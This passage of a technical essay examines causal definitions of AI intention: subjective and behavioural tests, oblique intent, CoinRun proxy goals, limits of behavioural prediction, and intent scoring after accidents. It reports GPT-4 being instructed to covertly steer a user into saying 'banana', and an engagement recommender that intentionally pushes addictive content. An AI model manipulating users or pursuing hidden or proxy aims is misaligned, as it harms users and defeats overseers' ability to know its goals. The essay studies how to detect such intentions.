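She cares about the client and the money to the same degree in every row. To see where the pattern comes from, let the benefits of an action be worth $v_1, \dots, v_n$, let the action cost $c$, and let doing nothing be worth 0. Guaranteeing a set $S$ of benefits makes doing nothing at least as good when

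$$\sum_{i \in S} v_i \;\ge\; \sum_{i} v_i - c, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad \sum_{i \notin S} v_i \;\le\; c.$$

The second inequality also describes when removing the benefits in $S$ would leave the agent with nothing to gain from the action. So in simple cases like this, the definition picks out the smallest sets of benefits whose removal has this effect.

In the middle row, the adviser would have given the same advice unpaid, so her decision didn't depend on the commission. That doesn't justify the row's result, because the same is true at a cost of 2, where the commission counts.

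A better defence is that silence is the wrong alternative to compare against. Suppose she could have recommended a rival product that is worth 12 to the client, takes the same effort and pays no commission. The rival is worth 12 − 5 = 7 to her, so she prefers the product that pays her. Guaranteeing the commission raises the rival's value to her to 10, while holding the client's benefit at 10 lowers it to 5. Relative to the rival, then, she intends the commission but not the client's benefit, which is what a regulator would want to know. If the reference set contains both silence and the rival, she intends both outcomes under the 2024 definition, each relative to a different alternative. But if silence is her only other option, the definition still doesn't classify the commission as intended.

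We could also redraw the model by grouping events that have identical causes and utilities of the same sign. Ashton suggests this for a plane owner with two insurance policies, either of which would be reason enough to plant the bomb. The client's benefit and the commission would then be grouped, and the adviser would intend both, whatever the cost. But the group would also include the free pen she gets from the product's provider, so she would count as intending to get that too.

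### The bomb on the plane

Ashton's model of the plane with a single policy lets us calculate what the owner intends. He either plants a bomb ($B = 1$) or goes shopping. With $E$ for the explosion, $I$ for the insurance payout and $L$ for the loss of life, the equations are

$$E = B \wedge U_E, \qquad I = E \wedge U_I, \qquad L = E \wedge U_L,$$

where the $U$s are random inputs. At first they all equal 1, so the bomb always works, the insurer always pays and everybody on board always dies. (Ashton has a further variable for the bomb's being on board, which makes no difference here.) The payout is worth 100 to the owner, shopping 1 and the deaths some negative amount, say −10. Planting the bomb is then worth 90.

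| What we guarantee | Value of going shopping | At least 90? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | no |
| The deaths | 1 − 10 = −9 | no |
| The payout | 1 + 100 = 101 | yes |
| The explosion, which brings the payout and the deaths | 1 + 100 − 10 = 91 | yes |

The owner intends the payout and the explosion but not the deaths. Ashton also concludes that the deaths are unintended, but this doesn't follow from the paper's wording of minimality, which compares a set only with smaller sets that still contain the outcome in question. The deaths and the payout together form the smallest sufficient set that contains the deaths, so the deaths would count as intended, and so would any other side effect. To exclude side effects, the definition has to require that no smaller set is sufficient, whether or not it contains the outcome.

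Ashton is less certain about the explosion, because the verdict may depend on the utility of a payout without an explosion, which is impossible in this model. The verdict on the payout depends on that utility too. Suppose the money is worth something to the owner only if the plane is gone, because an insurer that paid by mistake would demand it back. Guaranteeing the payout alone then leaves shopping worth 1. Guaranteeing the explosion still makes shopping worth 91, so the explosion is sufficient by itself and the payout belongs to no minimal set. Under the test, the owner now intends to blow up his plane but not to collect the insurance, even though the new utility function gives every outcome that can happen the same value as the original did.

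The law of oblique intent, which does cover these deaths, has two versions. In England and Wales, a judge tells the jury that they may infer intention only if they are sure that death or serious injury was virtually certain and that the defendant realised this. The US Model Penal Code has a similar category for results that a person knows to be practically certain. Under the second version, in a British draft bill, the test is what the defendant knew would happen if he succeeded in his purpose.

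Ashton's extension of the 2018 definition covers both versions. Suppose an agent intends to bring about $\hat o$ by doing $a$. It *obliquely intends* an outcome $o^*$ of some other variable, for a threshold $C$ between 0 and 1, if

$$P(o^* \mid do(a)) > C \qquad \text{or} \qquad P(o^* \mid do(a),\, \hat o) > C.$$

The second condition covers unreliable bombs. If the bomb has a 1.5% chance of going off, planting it is worth 0.015 × 90 = 1.35, still more than shopping. The passengers will probably survive, so the first condition fails at any sensible threshold. But if the owner gets his payout, the bomb must have gone off and killed them, so the second probability is 1.

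Ashton extends a 2015 definition by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues in the same way. Its test is whether the agent would act differently if an outcome were prevented, rather than guaranteed. The owner would go shopping instead of planting the bomb if the insurer could never pay, so he intends the payout. He would still plant it if the passengers could never die, so he doesn't intend their deaths. Because neither extension refers to the agent's utility, oblique intent should be easier to establish than direct intent.

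The extensions are too broad. Ashton notices that the owner obliquely intends not to go shopping. Tomorrow's sunrise would also count as obliquely intended if the model had a variable for it, since the first condition requires only that the outcome be highly probable. We would have to add the condition that the outcome would have been less likely if the agent had acted otherwise.

Ashton's paper on legal definitions of intent retells another exception, from the legal scholar J. C. Smith. A father throws his child out of a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause terrible injuries but that the fire would kill the child. Smith thinks the father shouldn't count as intending a result he was acting to avoid. If survival and injury are separate variables, the father obliquely intends the injury under Ashton's formula, because it is nearly certain given that the child survives. If a single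 variable records whether the child is unhurt, injured or dead, the injury doesn't count as obliquely intended, because the formula applies only to variables other than the one the agent intends to affect.

The plane example has the same problem, and there it affects direct intent. Suppose the modeller replaces the explosion and the deaths with one variable, the fate of the flight, which is either "lands safely" or "lost with all on board". As long as an explosion always kills everyone, this loses no information about what can happen. Guaranteeing that the flight is lost makes shopping worth 91, so the owner intentionally causes the flight to be lost with all on board, and the deaths become part of an outcome he directly intends.

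Ward and colleagues can reply that the model should be the agent's own. The owner dislikes the deaths and would rather blow up an empty plane, so a model in which the plane can't be empty misrepresents him. More generally, we might use separate variables for two outcomes whenever the agent values them differently and thinks one could happen without the other. This rule is reasonable, but it doesn't settle the case of an owner who gives the passengers no thought. His utility function doesn't require a separate variable for them, and his model may not include one.

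Another option is to keep the definition of intention narrow and assess blame separately, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do with their *degree of blameworthiness*. This is the increase in the probability of an outcome compared with an alternative action, reduced if the alternative would have been burdensome for the agent. The reliable bomb raises the probability of death from 0 to 1, and the alternative, going shopping, is easy, so the owner is fully to blame for deaths he didn't intend. With the unreliable bomb, his degree of blameworthiness for the same deaths is only 0.015. Ashton's second condition treats the two bombers alike, which is closer to how the law treats an assassin whose shot is unlikely to hit.

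Everyday speech counts more effects as intentional than the definition does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) discusses a man who is paid to pump water into a house and keeps pumping after he learns that the water is poisoned. He poisons the people inside intentionally, though he doesn't want to harm them. Ward and colleagues' phrase "intentionally causes" is therefore a little misleading. They say they are formalising the intention *with which* an agent acts, and the man at the pump acts with the intention of getting paid.

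### One outcome under several descriptions

Mediators raise a similar difficulty. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner open their paper with a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever and diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. In a variant, the side track loops back to the main track, and the five survive only because the trolley hits the man on the loop and stops. People typically find pulling the lever less permissible in the variant.

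Let $A = 1$ if the agent pulls the lever, $O_1 = 1$ if the five die and $O_2 = 1$ if the one man dies. In the ordinary case, $O_1 = 1 - A$ and $O_2 = A$. We can model the loop by changing the first equation to $O_1 = 1 - O_2$. If each death counts as −1, pulling the lever is worth −1 in both cases and leaving it alone is worth −5. If the one man's death were guaranteed, leaving the lever alone would be worth −6 in the ordinary case, which is still worse than pulling it, so the agent doesn't intend his death. In the loop, leaving the lever alone would then be worth −1, the same as pulling it, so the agent does intend his death.

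This fits what people tend to say, but the trolley is stopped by the impact, not the death. If we add a variable for the impact and treat the death as its effect, the definition implies that the agent intends only that the trolley hit the man. Few people would accept this as an excuse. The definition also implies that an agent who thought only of blocking the track would still intend the impact, because guaranteeing a mediator of this kind is enough to secure the result. Whether an outcome counts as intended depends on its variable's place in the graph, not on how the agent thinks of it.

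Philosophers usually think that whether an act is intentional depends on how it is described. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action, Donald Davidson held that an action is something a person does that is "intentional under some description". The same movement of the head may be a sign of agreement or an attempt to shake off an insect.

A recent logic makes intentions depend on descriptions in a precise way. In *hyperintensional* contexts, replacing one sentence with another that is true in exactly the same possible worlds can turn a truth into a falsehood. Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, argue that intention is such a context. They give three examples in which someone knows that two propositions are equivalent and intends only one:

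- A dental patient accepts a treatment that gives him a 50% chance of keeping his teeth, which he would otherwise certainly lose. He intends to save them with a 50% chance, but not to lose them with a 50% chance.
- A citizen pays her taxes to stay out of trouble, knowing that the monarch always spends the money on ceremonies. She doesn't intend to pay for ceremonies.
- A railway clerk sells a customer a ticket for service (2;13), which by the station's numbering leaves platform 2 at 13:00. The clerk intends to hand over the ticket with that number and isn't thinking about the time or the platform.

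In their logic, a person intends $\varphi$ in a world $w$ if two conditions hold:

$$R(w) \subseteq [\![\varphi]\!] \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(w) \in s(\varphi).$$

$R(w)$ is the set of worlds in which the person's intentions succeed, and $\varphi$ has to be true in all of them. $f(w)$ is the decision problem the person is working on, and $s(\varphi)$ is the set of problems that $\varphi$ at least partly solves. An earlier theory by Beddor and Goldstein (2023) represents a decision problem as a way of dividing up the possible worlds, so it can't distinguish two simple sentences that are true in the same worlds. Khaitovich and Özgün instead treat decision problems as basic objects, so "the customer gets a ticket for (2;13)" can solve the clerk's problem while "the customer gets a ticket for a 13:00 train" does not.

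The counterfactual test handles two of their examples without this machinery. The patient would lose his teeth even without the treatment, so guaranteeing the loss if he refuses treatment changes nothing, and he doesn't intend it. Paying for ceremonies is an effect of paying taxes. If we guaranteed that effect but not the tax payment, the citizen would still be in trouble, so she doesn't intend to pay for the ceremonies. Causal models allow finer distinctions here than sets of possible worlds, because we can intervene on just one of two variables that always occur together.

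The clerk's case is different because the number, the time and the platform aren't causes and effects of one another. Under the station's rules, no intervention could give the customer a ticket for (2;13) that leaves at 14:00. The natural model has one variable, the ticket, with 48 values. The definition then implies that the clerk intentionally causes the customer to get this ticket, and it doesn't favor one description of the ticket over another. The same question could arise for a recommender. If a variable for what the user is doing at 2 a.m. has only the values "watching" and "asleep", then a system that intentionally causes the user to watch also intentionally causes the user not to sleep.

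We could repair this by adding Khaitovich and Özgün's second condition to the test, so that an outcome counts as intended only under descriptions that bear on the agent's decision problem. That problem is easy to state for the clerk, who has a pile of numbered tickets, but it may not be for a trained network, and the definition would then depend on something other than probabilities, utilities and causal links. Ignorance is easier to deal with. Khaitovich and Özgün mention a vegan who doesn't intend to avoid cysteine, which they say comes from animal products, because she has never heard of it. Her own causal model would have no variable for cysteine.

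### Reasons and causes

Even if the variables are right and every outcome has only one description, the test might still find a reason that the agent had but didn't act on. In 1963 Davidson analysed a reason for an action as a favourable attitude to actions of some kind, together with the belief that the action is of that kind. People have many such reasons, and in his view they act on the ones that cause the action.

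The test has no such requirement. Suppose the adviser loses 2 units of utility by giving her advice, so that either the client's benefit or the commission would have been enough reason to give it, but she thought only of the client when she decided. Her utilities are unchanged, so the test still counts her as intending the commission, although it played no part in her decision. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that agents maximise expected utility. This problem does not arise for an agent that actually decides that way, because everything it values enters into the choice, but it does arise if the utility function is only our summary of how the agent behaves.

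In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe rejected the idea that intentions are causes. She held that calling an action intentional describes it in a way that answers a certain kind of "Why?" and does not report a mental event behind it. Some views likewise explain action by its purpose rather than by a mental cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a common objection to them is that a person can have an intention that plays no part in what they do, so something causal must connect the intention to the action. Defenders reply that acting in order to get something is a basic relation, not a mental state that happens to accompany the action.

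Anscombe also came close to stating the counterfactual test. She wrote that we contradict someone's intention if we tell them that the result "will happen whether you do P or not". *A Counterfactual View of Intention* (Compagno, 2024) builds on this remark. Smoking causes both pleasure and lung damage, but smokers intend only the pleasure, because they would quit if cigarettes stopped giving them pleasure and carry on if cigarettes stopped harming their lungs. Compagno argues that such an intention can't be a cause, for two reasons. It seems to run from the effect back to the action, whereas causes precede their effects, and it selects only some of the action's effects, whereas a cause brings about all of its effects.

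Neither argument is decisive against Davidson. On his view, the smoker lights up because of a present desire for pleasure and a present belief that smoking will bring it. Both come before the smoking, and they would cause it even if the cigarette gave no pleasure. His view also doesn't require the desire to cause only the effects the smoker intends. The desire causes the smoking, which causes both damage and pleasure, and the smoker intends the pleasure because that is what the desire is for.

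Compagno and Zennaro (2026), in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, turn Anscombe's side of the dispute into a formal model. They represent an intention as a relation between two causal models: the world as it would have gone without the agent, and the world as it went with the agent. They call the combination a *structural final model*. To build one, we take a model with a variable $X$ that the agent controls and an effect $Y$ that it cares about. We make a copy with the same random inputs, and in the copy we replace the function for $X$:

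$$do^\star(X^\star = f(y)).$$

Here $y$ is the value $Y$ would have had if the agent had left things alone, and starred variables belong to the copy, which is the world we observe. So the agent responds to what would otherwise have happened. The function $f$ needn't be optimal, so the agent needn't be rational, which the authors count as an advantage over Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner.

They illustrate the idea with a heater. The weather is cold or warm with equal probability. Left alone, the heater is on or off with equal probability whatever the weather. The room is warm if the weather is warm or the heater is on. If the room would otherwise be cold, the agent turns the heater on. If not, $f$ sets it to off.

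| Weather | Heater, left alone | Room, left alone | Heater, with the agent | Room, with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | off | cold | on | warm |
| cold | on | warm | off | cold |
| warm | off | warm | off | warm |
| warm | on | warm | off | warm |

With the agent, the heater runs half the time in cold weather and never in warm weather. Without the agent, whether the heater runs doesn't depend on the weather. Compagno and Zennaro propose to detect agents by such unexpected dependencies, and a standard statistical test detected this dependency in 10,000 simulated cases. But the room is cold in one setting out of four with or without the agent, because in the second row the agent turns off a heater that was keeping the room warm. The simplest fix is to assume that the heater stays off unless someone turns it on.

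Compagno and Zennaro say that earlier models fail several requirements. One group of models includes the agent's intentions as ordinary variables. Compagno and Zennaro object that such a variable links an effect back to its cause, which creates a loop. In the heater example, the temperature would affect the intention, the intention would affect the heater, and the heater would affect the temperature. They extend the criticism to models with decision and utility variables, citing Ward and colleagues.

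Influence models don't have this fault, which would be serious. Ward and colleagues require the graph to be acyclic, and none of their variables stands for an intention. The heater is a decision that depends on the weather, and the temperature depends on both. Suppose cold and warm weather are equally likely, warmth is worth 3, and running the heater costs 1. Heating only in cold weather is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5, and never heating is worth 1.5. Guaranteeing warmth in cold weather raises the value of never heating to 3, so the agent intends the warmth when the weather is cold. No arrow runs from the temperature back to the heater, because we find the intention by comparing policies from outside the graph. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also use only acyclic models.

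If the agent checked the room before acting, an influence model would need two temperature variables, one for before it acts and one for after. But a structural final model also has two, one for the temperature without the agent and one for the temperature with it.

They make a stronger complaint when they ask for a self-contained causal model that can be tested before any agent interferes. A decision variable has no function until we supply a policy, so we can't work out from an influence model alone what would have happened without the agent. The reference policies partly fill this gap, since they often include doing nothing, but the modeller has to choose them.

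Structural final models so far allow only one goal variable, but Alice gave to charity for three reasons. If we test her motives one at a time, she keeps giving no matter which benefit we guarantee, and we would wrongly conclude that she gives for no reason. The models also apply to a thermostat as easily as to a person, and Compagno accepts that they can't by themselves show that something is an action. Compagno and Zennaro also assume that the agent knows the true causal graph, which excludes the nephew who didn't recognise his uncle. For agents with mistaken or partial beliefs, *Intents in Actions* cites Halpern and Friedenberg (2025) as work that takes the agent's knowledge into account.

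## Inferring intention from behaviour

Every calculation so far began with the agent's utilities and its causal model. We could work out that Bob burned down his garage for the insurance because we had put values on the payment, the fire and Alice's car. We can't look up such values in a trained network. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second definition, *behavioural intention*, which doesn't mention utility. To apply it, we guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes what it does.

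### Policy oracles

A policy covers only the situation the agent is in, but the test also depends on what the agent would do if the situation were different. Ward and colleagues represent this with a *policy oracle*, $\Gamma$, which takes an intervention on a model and returns the policy the agent would adopt under that intervention. For the unaltered model $\mathcal{M}$, it returns the agent's actual policy, $\pi = \Gamma(\mathcal{M})$. Because the agent can respond to the intervention, Hammond and colleagues would class it as a pre-policy intervention.

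In a setting $e$, the agent *behaviourally intends* to cause what happens to the variables in $O$ if there is a minimal set of variables $\mathbf{Y}$ containing $O$, with minimal sets of settings $\mathbf{W}$ that include $e$ for the variables in $O$, such that

$$\Gamma(\mathcal{M}) \neq \Gamma(\mathcal{M}_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi\mid\mathbf{W}}}).$$

The model on the right has the guarantee. The rest of the definition is the same as for subjective intention, except that it uses a change of policy instead of a comparison of utilities. For instance, Bob would reveal his intention if he left the garage alone after hearing that the insurer would pay him anyway.

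Under this definition, anything that adapts to interventions can count as having intentions, including many systems we wouldn't normally call agents. Ward and colleagues accept this, and say the definition suits a system better the more closely the system resembles a utility maximiser.

### When the two definitions agree

Behavioural and subjective intention provably coincide under two assumptions. The first is *robust optimality*, which means that the policy $\Gamma$ returns maximises expected utility under every intervention. The second is a tie-breaking rule under which the agent follows $\pi$ instead of the reference policy $\hat\pi$ only if $\pi$ is strictly better.

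To see why this works, suppose the agent is choosing between $\pi$ and $\hat\pi$. Let $V$ be a policy's expected utility in the original model and $V_{\mathbf{W}}$ its expected utility with the guarantee. The guarantee only fixes variables at values that $\pi$ would give them anyway, so it leaves the value of $\pi$ unchanged:

$$V_{\mathbf{W}}(\pi) = V(\pi).$$

If the agent drops $\pi$ for $\hat\pi$ under the guarantee, robust optimality implies that $V_{\mathbf{W}}(\hat\pi) \ge V_{\mathbf{W}}(\pi) = V(\pi)$, which is the inequality in the definition of subjective intention. Conversely, suppose that inequality holds. If it is strict, $\pi$ is no longer optimal and the agent must drop it. If the two sides are equal, optimality allows either policy, and the tie rule makes the agent switch. So the agent switches under exactly those guarantees that satisfy the inequality, and both definitions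 have the same minimal guarantees.

Without robust optimality, the test can miss real intentions or attribute ones that don't exist. Someone who waters her plants partly out of habit may continue after we guarantee that they will grow, so the test misses her intention to make them grow. An agent that changes its behaviour in response to any news will seem to intend whatever we guarantee. Robust optimality also requires the agent to respond correctly to the world as it is, so an agent with false beliefs about its surroundings may not satisfy it.

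The recommender example shows why we need the tie rule. If we guarantee that drama fans will watch, "always comedy" scores 1, the same as the addictive policy. A robustly optimal recommender could then switch or keep showing addictive content. If it didn't switch, the test would find no intention, even though there is a subjective one. Subtracting 0.01 for showing addictive content would break the tie, because the addictive policy would then score 0.99 and the recommender would have to switch.

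The tie rule also keeps the theorem from applying to the comparison people care about most, between the addictive policy and the helpful one. Both earn 1, so a recommender that follows the addictive policy violates the rule if the helpful policy is the reference. Without the rule, a robustly optimal recommender could switch from the addictive policy to the helpful one when we guarantee something irrelevant to its choice, because both are optimal throughout. The test would count this switch as a sign of intention.

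### The coin at the end of the level

Ward and colleagues first applied the definition to two agents that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game in which the player avoids obstacles and collects a coin. By default, the player starts at the left end of a level and the coin is at the right end. An agent trained on such levels learned to run to the right. When the researchers put the coin in front of it, it ignored the coin and kept running to the end. The other agent, trained on levels with the coin in different places, went for the coin wherever it was. On the behavioural test, the second agent intended to get the coin and the first did not.

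Ward and colleagues showed only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself for the first agent's behaviour. It could still have been one reason among several, as the tax deduction was for Alice's donation. Ruling this out would require searching every minimal set that contains the coin, as the definition calls for, which they say is infeasible.

Moving a coin is also different from guaranteeing it, because the agent still has to pick it up. If the coin were guaranteed, the game would credit it to the agent whatever the agent did, and an agent that wanted only the coin could stand still. The experiment is good evidence about what each agent pursues, but it isn't quite the test in the definition.

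It's also unclear whether either agent changed its policy. A trained network applies the same function from screen images to moves in every level, wherever the coin is. The second agent adapted only if "policy" means its route through a particular level. Alternatively, we could treat the training process as the oracle by intervening on the environment, training the agent again, and comparing the two networks.

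This second option fits an argument in Ashton and Franklin's *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2022). A *model-free* learner finds out by trial and error which actions bring reward. It has no model for predicting their effects, and after training it just looks up an action for each state. Ashton and Franklin compare this to System 1, psychologists' term for fast, intuitive thinking. They argue that such a learner can still have intentions. Philosophers already count many habitual actions as intentional, and legal definitions of intent don't require planning. On the legal philosopher R. A. Duff's definition, someone who acts in order to bring about a result wants that result, believes the action might produce it, and acts because of that belief. The reward can substitute for the want. Training makes an action more frequent if it tends to produce the reward, and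 this partly substitutes for the belief.

Ashton and Franklin admit that this may stretch the word "belief" too far. They also consider another of Duff's tests, whether the agent would regard its action as a failure if the result didn't occur. Many learners estimate how much reward to expect from each state, so they could register something like disappointment. Ashton and Franklin conclude that we can call a model-free learner intentional only when we consider it together with the environment it trained in.

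Suppose a robot gets 3 points if a plant grows and loses 1 for watering it. By trial and error, it learns to water whenever the soil is dry. If we then swap the plant for a variety that grows without water, the robot keeps watering, because the soil is still dry and it has no other information. By the behavioural test, it never intended the plant to grow. If we retrain the robot with the new variety, watering earns 2 points and doing nothing earns 3, so it learns to do nothing. The test then gives the answer we would expect, that the robot intended the plant to grow. But this version tests the robot and its training together, and running it on a large model would take a great deal of compute.

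Telling means from side effects also requires a causal model from outside the agent. Ashton and Franklin give the example of a recommender that maximises engagement. It might intend to change its users' preferences if changing them is a necessary step towards the engagement it achieves, but a simple model-free system can't do the analysis that would show this.

### What observation leaves open

If retraining is too expensive, one alternative is to infer an agent's aims from a record of its ordinary behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that such a record can settle little, even for a very capable agent. They assume that an AI system acts as if it were maximising expected utility in some internal causal model, and that this model is correct about the effects of every decision in the training environment. They then ask what the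 system will do when the environment changes.

In their main example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, A and B. There are five equally common kinds of patient, two of which have a certain blood pressure. B works for both of those kinds, and A works for only one. The system then has to treat patients of all five kinds while another drug holds their blood pressure at that level. The records don't show how the other three kinds would respond at that level. In one internal model that fits the records, B would help two of those three kinds and A none, while in another that also fits, A would help all three and B none.

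| | Success rate of A | Success rate of B | Better treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training, under both models | 0.4 | 0.6 | B |
| Blood pressure fixed, first model | 0.2 | 0.8 | B |
| Blood pressure fixed, second model | 0.8 | 0.4 | A |

We can't tell from the records which model the system has, so we can't tell which treatment it will choose. Bellot and colleagues work out exactly when we could. Let $Y$ be utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $P_d(z)$ be the probability that the variable $Z$ takes the value $z$ by itself when the system makes decision $d$. If we fix $Z$ at $z$ and the system observes nothing else, we can rule out a decision $d^*$ if and only if some other decision $d$ satisfies

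$$P_d(z)\,\mathbb{E}_d[Y \mid z] \;>\; P_{d^*}(z)\,\mathbb{E}_{d^*}[Y \mid z] + 1 - P_{d^*}(z).$$

The left side is the worst case for $d$, in which it fails for everyone whose response we haven't seen, and the right side is the best case for $d^*$. To rule out treatment A, we would need 0.4 to be greater than 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. If nine patients in ten had this blood pressure anyway, with the same success rates among them, we would compare 0.9 with 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55 and could rule out A.

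Guaranteeing an outcome is an intervention of the same kind. If the outcome rarely occurs without the agent's help, we may not be able to infer from a record of the agent's normal behaviour how it would respond to the guarantee.

These bounds assume that we know what the system is maximising. It may instead have learned a proxy, as the first CoinRun agent did. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so no record of that training could have shown which of the two the agent was pursuing. Bellot and colleagues show that we can infer nothing about a system's choices in a new environment if we know nothing about how its proxy relates to the measured goal. If we know the two are closely related, we can still set bounds, but they are wider. In the medical example, B's advantage over A with blood pressure fixed is at least −0.4 if the system maximises the measured outcome. If we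 know only that its proxy for health agrees with a good measured outcome at least 90% of the time, the lower bound falls to −0.64. Observing the system in several altered environments, such as CoinRun levels with the coin moved, narrows the bounds.

Observing a system in a single environment can never show whether it intends to be fair, as Bellot and colleagues define this. They say that a system "intends" to be fair if, in its own model, changing a person's sex or race would make no difference to the expected utility of its decision. This differs from the counterfactual test, but it also depends on the system's own counterfactual beliefs. If the average utility for the group in question is 0.7, changing sex or race could shift the expected utility by anything from −0.7 to 0.3. This range always has a width of 1 and includes 0, so we could never conclude that the system intends to be unfair,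 or that it is even close to being fair.

### Scoring the evidence after an accident

Investigators often have more to go on than a record. After a self-driving car hits someone, they may have the car's software and can compute what it would have done in other circumstances. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, propose a way to score evidence of intent in such cases. For a given state $s$ and a suspected aim, such as a collision, they calculate three probabilities of reaching it: $P_{\max}$ under the policy that makes it most likely, $P_{\min}$ under the policy that makes it least likely, and $P_\pi$ under the agent's own policy. The *agency* $\sigma$ measures how much the agent's choices matter, and the *intention quotient* $\rho$ measures how close the agent comes to pursuing the aim as well as possible:

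$$\sigma(s) = P_{\max} - P_{\min}, \qquad \rho_\pi(s) = \frac{P_\pi - P_{\min}}{P_{\max} - P_{\min}}.$$

If the car could make the probability of a collision as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, and its own policy makes it 0.7, then $\sigma$ = 0.8 and $\rho$ = 0.75. For a sequence of states, the method averages the quotients, giving more weight to states with more agency. If the result is unclear, it generates similar scenarios and includes them in the average.

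*Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis that develops the method further, applies it to a simulated car that hits a pedestrian at a crossing, on a slippery road with a parked truck blocking the view. The thesis requires an agency of at least 0.5, and treats a quotient of 0.75 or more as evidence of intent and 0.25 or less as evidence against it. In the original accident, the quotient was 0.73 but the agency only 0.18, because the car could do little to change the outcome. Scenarios with a drier road, a clear view or a more reckless pedestrian gave the car more control, and they separated three drivers written for the experiment:

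| Driver | Scenarios analysed | Intention quotient | Agency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | intent |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 (the limit) | 0.53 | 0.64 | undecided |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | no intent |

The scores match how the drivers were built, although nobody has yet compared them with people's judgements. The method also works for suboptimal agents, which the equivalence theorem excludes.

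However, the quotient measures something different from the counterfactual test. The driver that ignores pedestrians would drive the same way if a collision were certain, so by that test it doesn't intend to hit anyone, but the quotient doesn't settle whether it does. The difference is greater for side effects. By setting fire to his garage, Bob makes the destruction of Alice's car as likely as he can, so his quotient for that outcome is 1, the same as for the insurance payment. The quotient therefore can't distinguish what an agent aims for from what it foresees, or even from what it causes without noticing.

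Both methods require someone to name the suspected aim. In *The structure of intentional action*, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts try to avoid this by proposing five statistical measures of the relation between an agent's actions and its environment. These include how uncertain the action is given the agent's surroundings, how much past actions reveal about the next one, and how little any single event predicts the action. They expect model-free learners to score lower than learners that plan with a model, but have not tested this yet. The helpful and the addictive recommender would both score zero for uncertainty, because what each one observes determines its choice. Even a high score on all five measures would show only that an action was intentional, not what the agent intended.

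### Guarantees in words

Unlike a game-playing network, a language model can be told that an outcome is guaranteed. Ward and colleagues tried this with GPT-4. They argue that GPT-4 is close to a robustly optimal policy oracle because it adapts to what it reads in the prompt and performs well across a wide range of tasks. They gave it a scenario, added a sentence that fixed an outcome, and checked whether the meaning of its reply changed.

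In one dialogue, a user who thought they were having a heart attack asked GPT-4 whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call the emergency services and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, provided the user wasn't allergic to it. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek medical help.

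In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". Asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user's question already mentioned a banana, GPT-4 agreed and stopped hinting, but if the question mentioned an apple, it kept hinting at the banana. So it intended the user to say "banana" and not "apple". They then told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It wrote in its reasoning that it needed to get "monkey" first, and it moved on to "banana" once the user had said "monkey", so getting the user to say "monkey" was an intended means. These dialogues are a useful check on the method because we know what the aim was, but for the same reason we learn little about GPT-4 from them that we didn't already know from the instructions.

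The test gave a strange result when a user asked GPT-4 to translate a French text with dangerous content into English. GPT-4 translated it, but refused when the user made the same request and claimed to know the content already. Its behaviour changed when the user's knowledge was guaranteed, so by the definition it had intended the user to have that knowledge.

Ward and colleagues offer two readings. On the first, the definition is wrong about GPT-4 because it assumes the wrong causal model. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about, just as Louis didn't recognise his uncle. When the added sentence named the subject, GPT-4 understood what it was translating and stopped. In that case it hadn't intended to pass on the knowledge. On the second reading, GPT-4 understood the text from the start, but naming the subject changed its goals. Its training had taught it to be both helpful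 and harmless. It put helpfulness first until the added sentence led it to put harmlessness first. If so, it may have intended the user to know.

On both readings, the problem lies in the same step of the equivalence proof. A guarantee is supposed to leave the value of the original policy unchanged, so that the agent switches only because an alternative has become as good. Here the added sentence made translating look worse, either because GPT-4 learned what the text was or because it now cared more about avoiding harm. If GPT-4 had been aiming at the user's knowledge, we would expect it to treat the translation as unnecessary, but it treated the translation as forbidden. The behavioural definition does not capture this difference because it depends only on whether the policy changed.

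Two control prompts could help. One would name the subject of the text without guaranteeing that the user knows the content, and the other would give that guarantee without naming the subject. If GPT-4 refused the first and translated the second, the guarantee would have had nothing to do with its refusal. The ambulance dialogue needs a similar control, because the news that an ambulance is coming may suggest that a professional has already heard the symptoms. That could make recommending aspirin seem safer, whatever GPT-4 had intended before.

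More generally, a sentence in a prompt doesn't tell the model everything, such as how the user came to know something or why they mention it. Bellot and colleagues prove that if an AI system knows only that some part of its environment has changed, and not how, then observers can't use its past behaviour to rule out any decision. A stated guarantee is more specific, but the model still has to work out what it leaves unsaid, and we can't see how it does that.

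These dialogues are now historical, but the same difficulties would arise with a current model. One is that language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two replies may differ even if the added sentence had no effect. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) addresses this by first reducing a reply to a more abstract description, such as whether the model helped or refused. The method then infers the randomness behind the observed reply at that level, keeps it fixed, and works out what the description would have been under a different prompt. This allows a comparison of what the replies do, ignoring differences of wording, though someone still has to choose the description.

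A model may also fail to react for reasons unrelated to its aims. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers interrupted a model's reasoning at 240 points during a grid task and inserted a claim that its second choice of move was correct. The more settled the model's choice was, the less the claim changed it (a correlation of −0.42). Much of this correlation arose because choices become more settled as reasoning goes on, but a weaker one remained after the researchers controlled for that. The claims were about the right move and were inserted into the model's own reasoning, so they differ from guarantees given by a user. But if guarantees work similarly, a model that has already settled on a choice may ignore one even when it concerns the outcome the model is pursuing.

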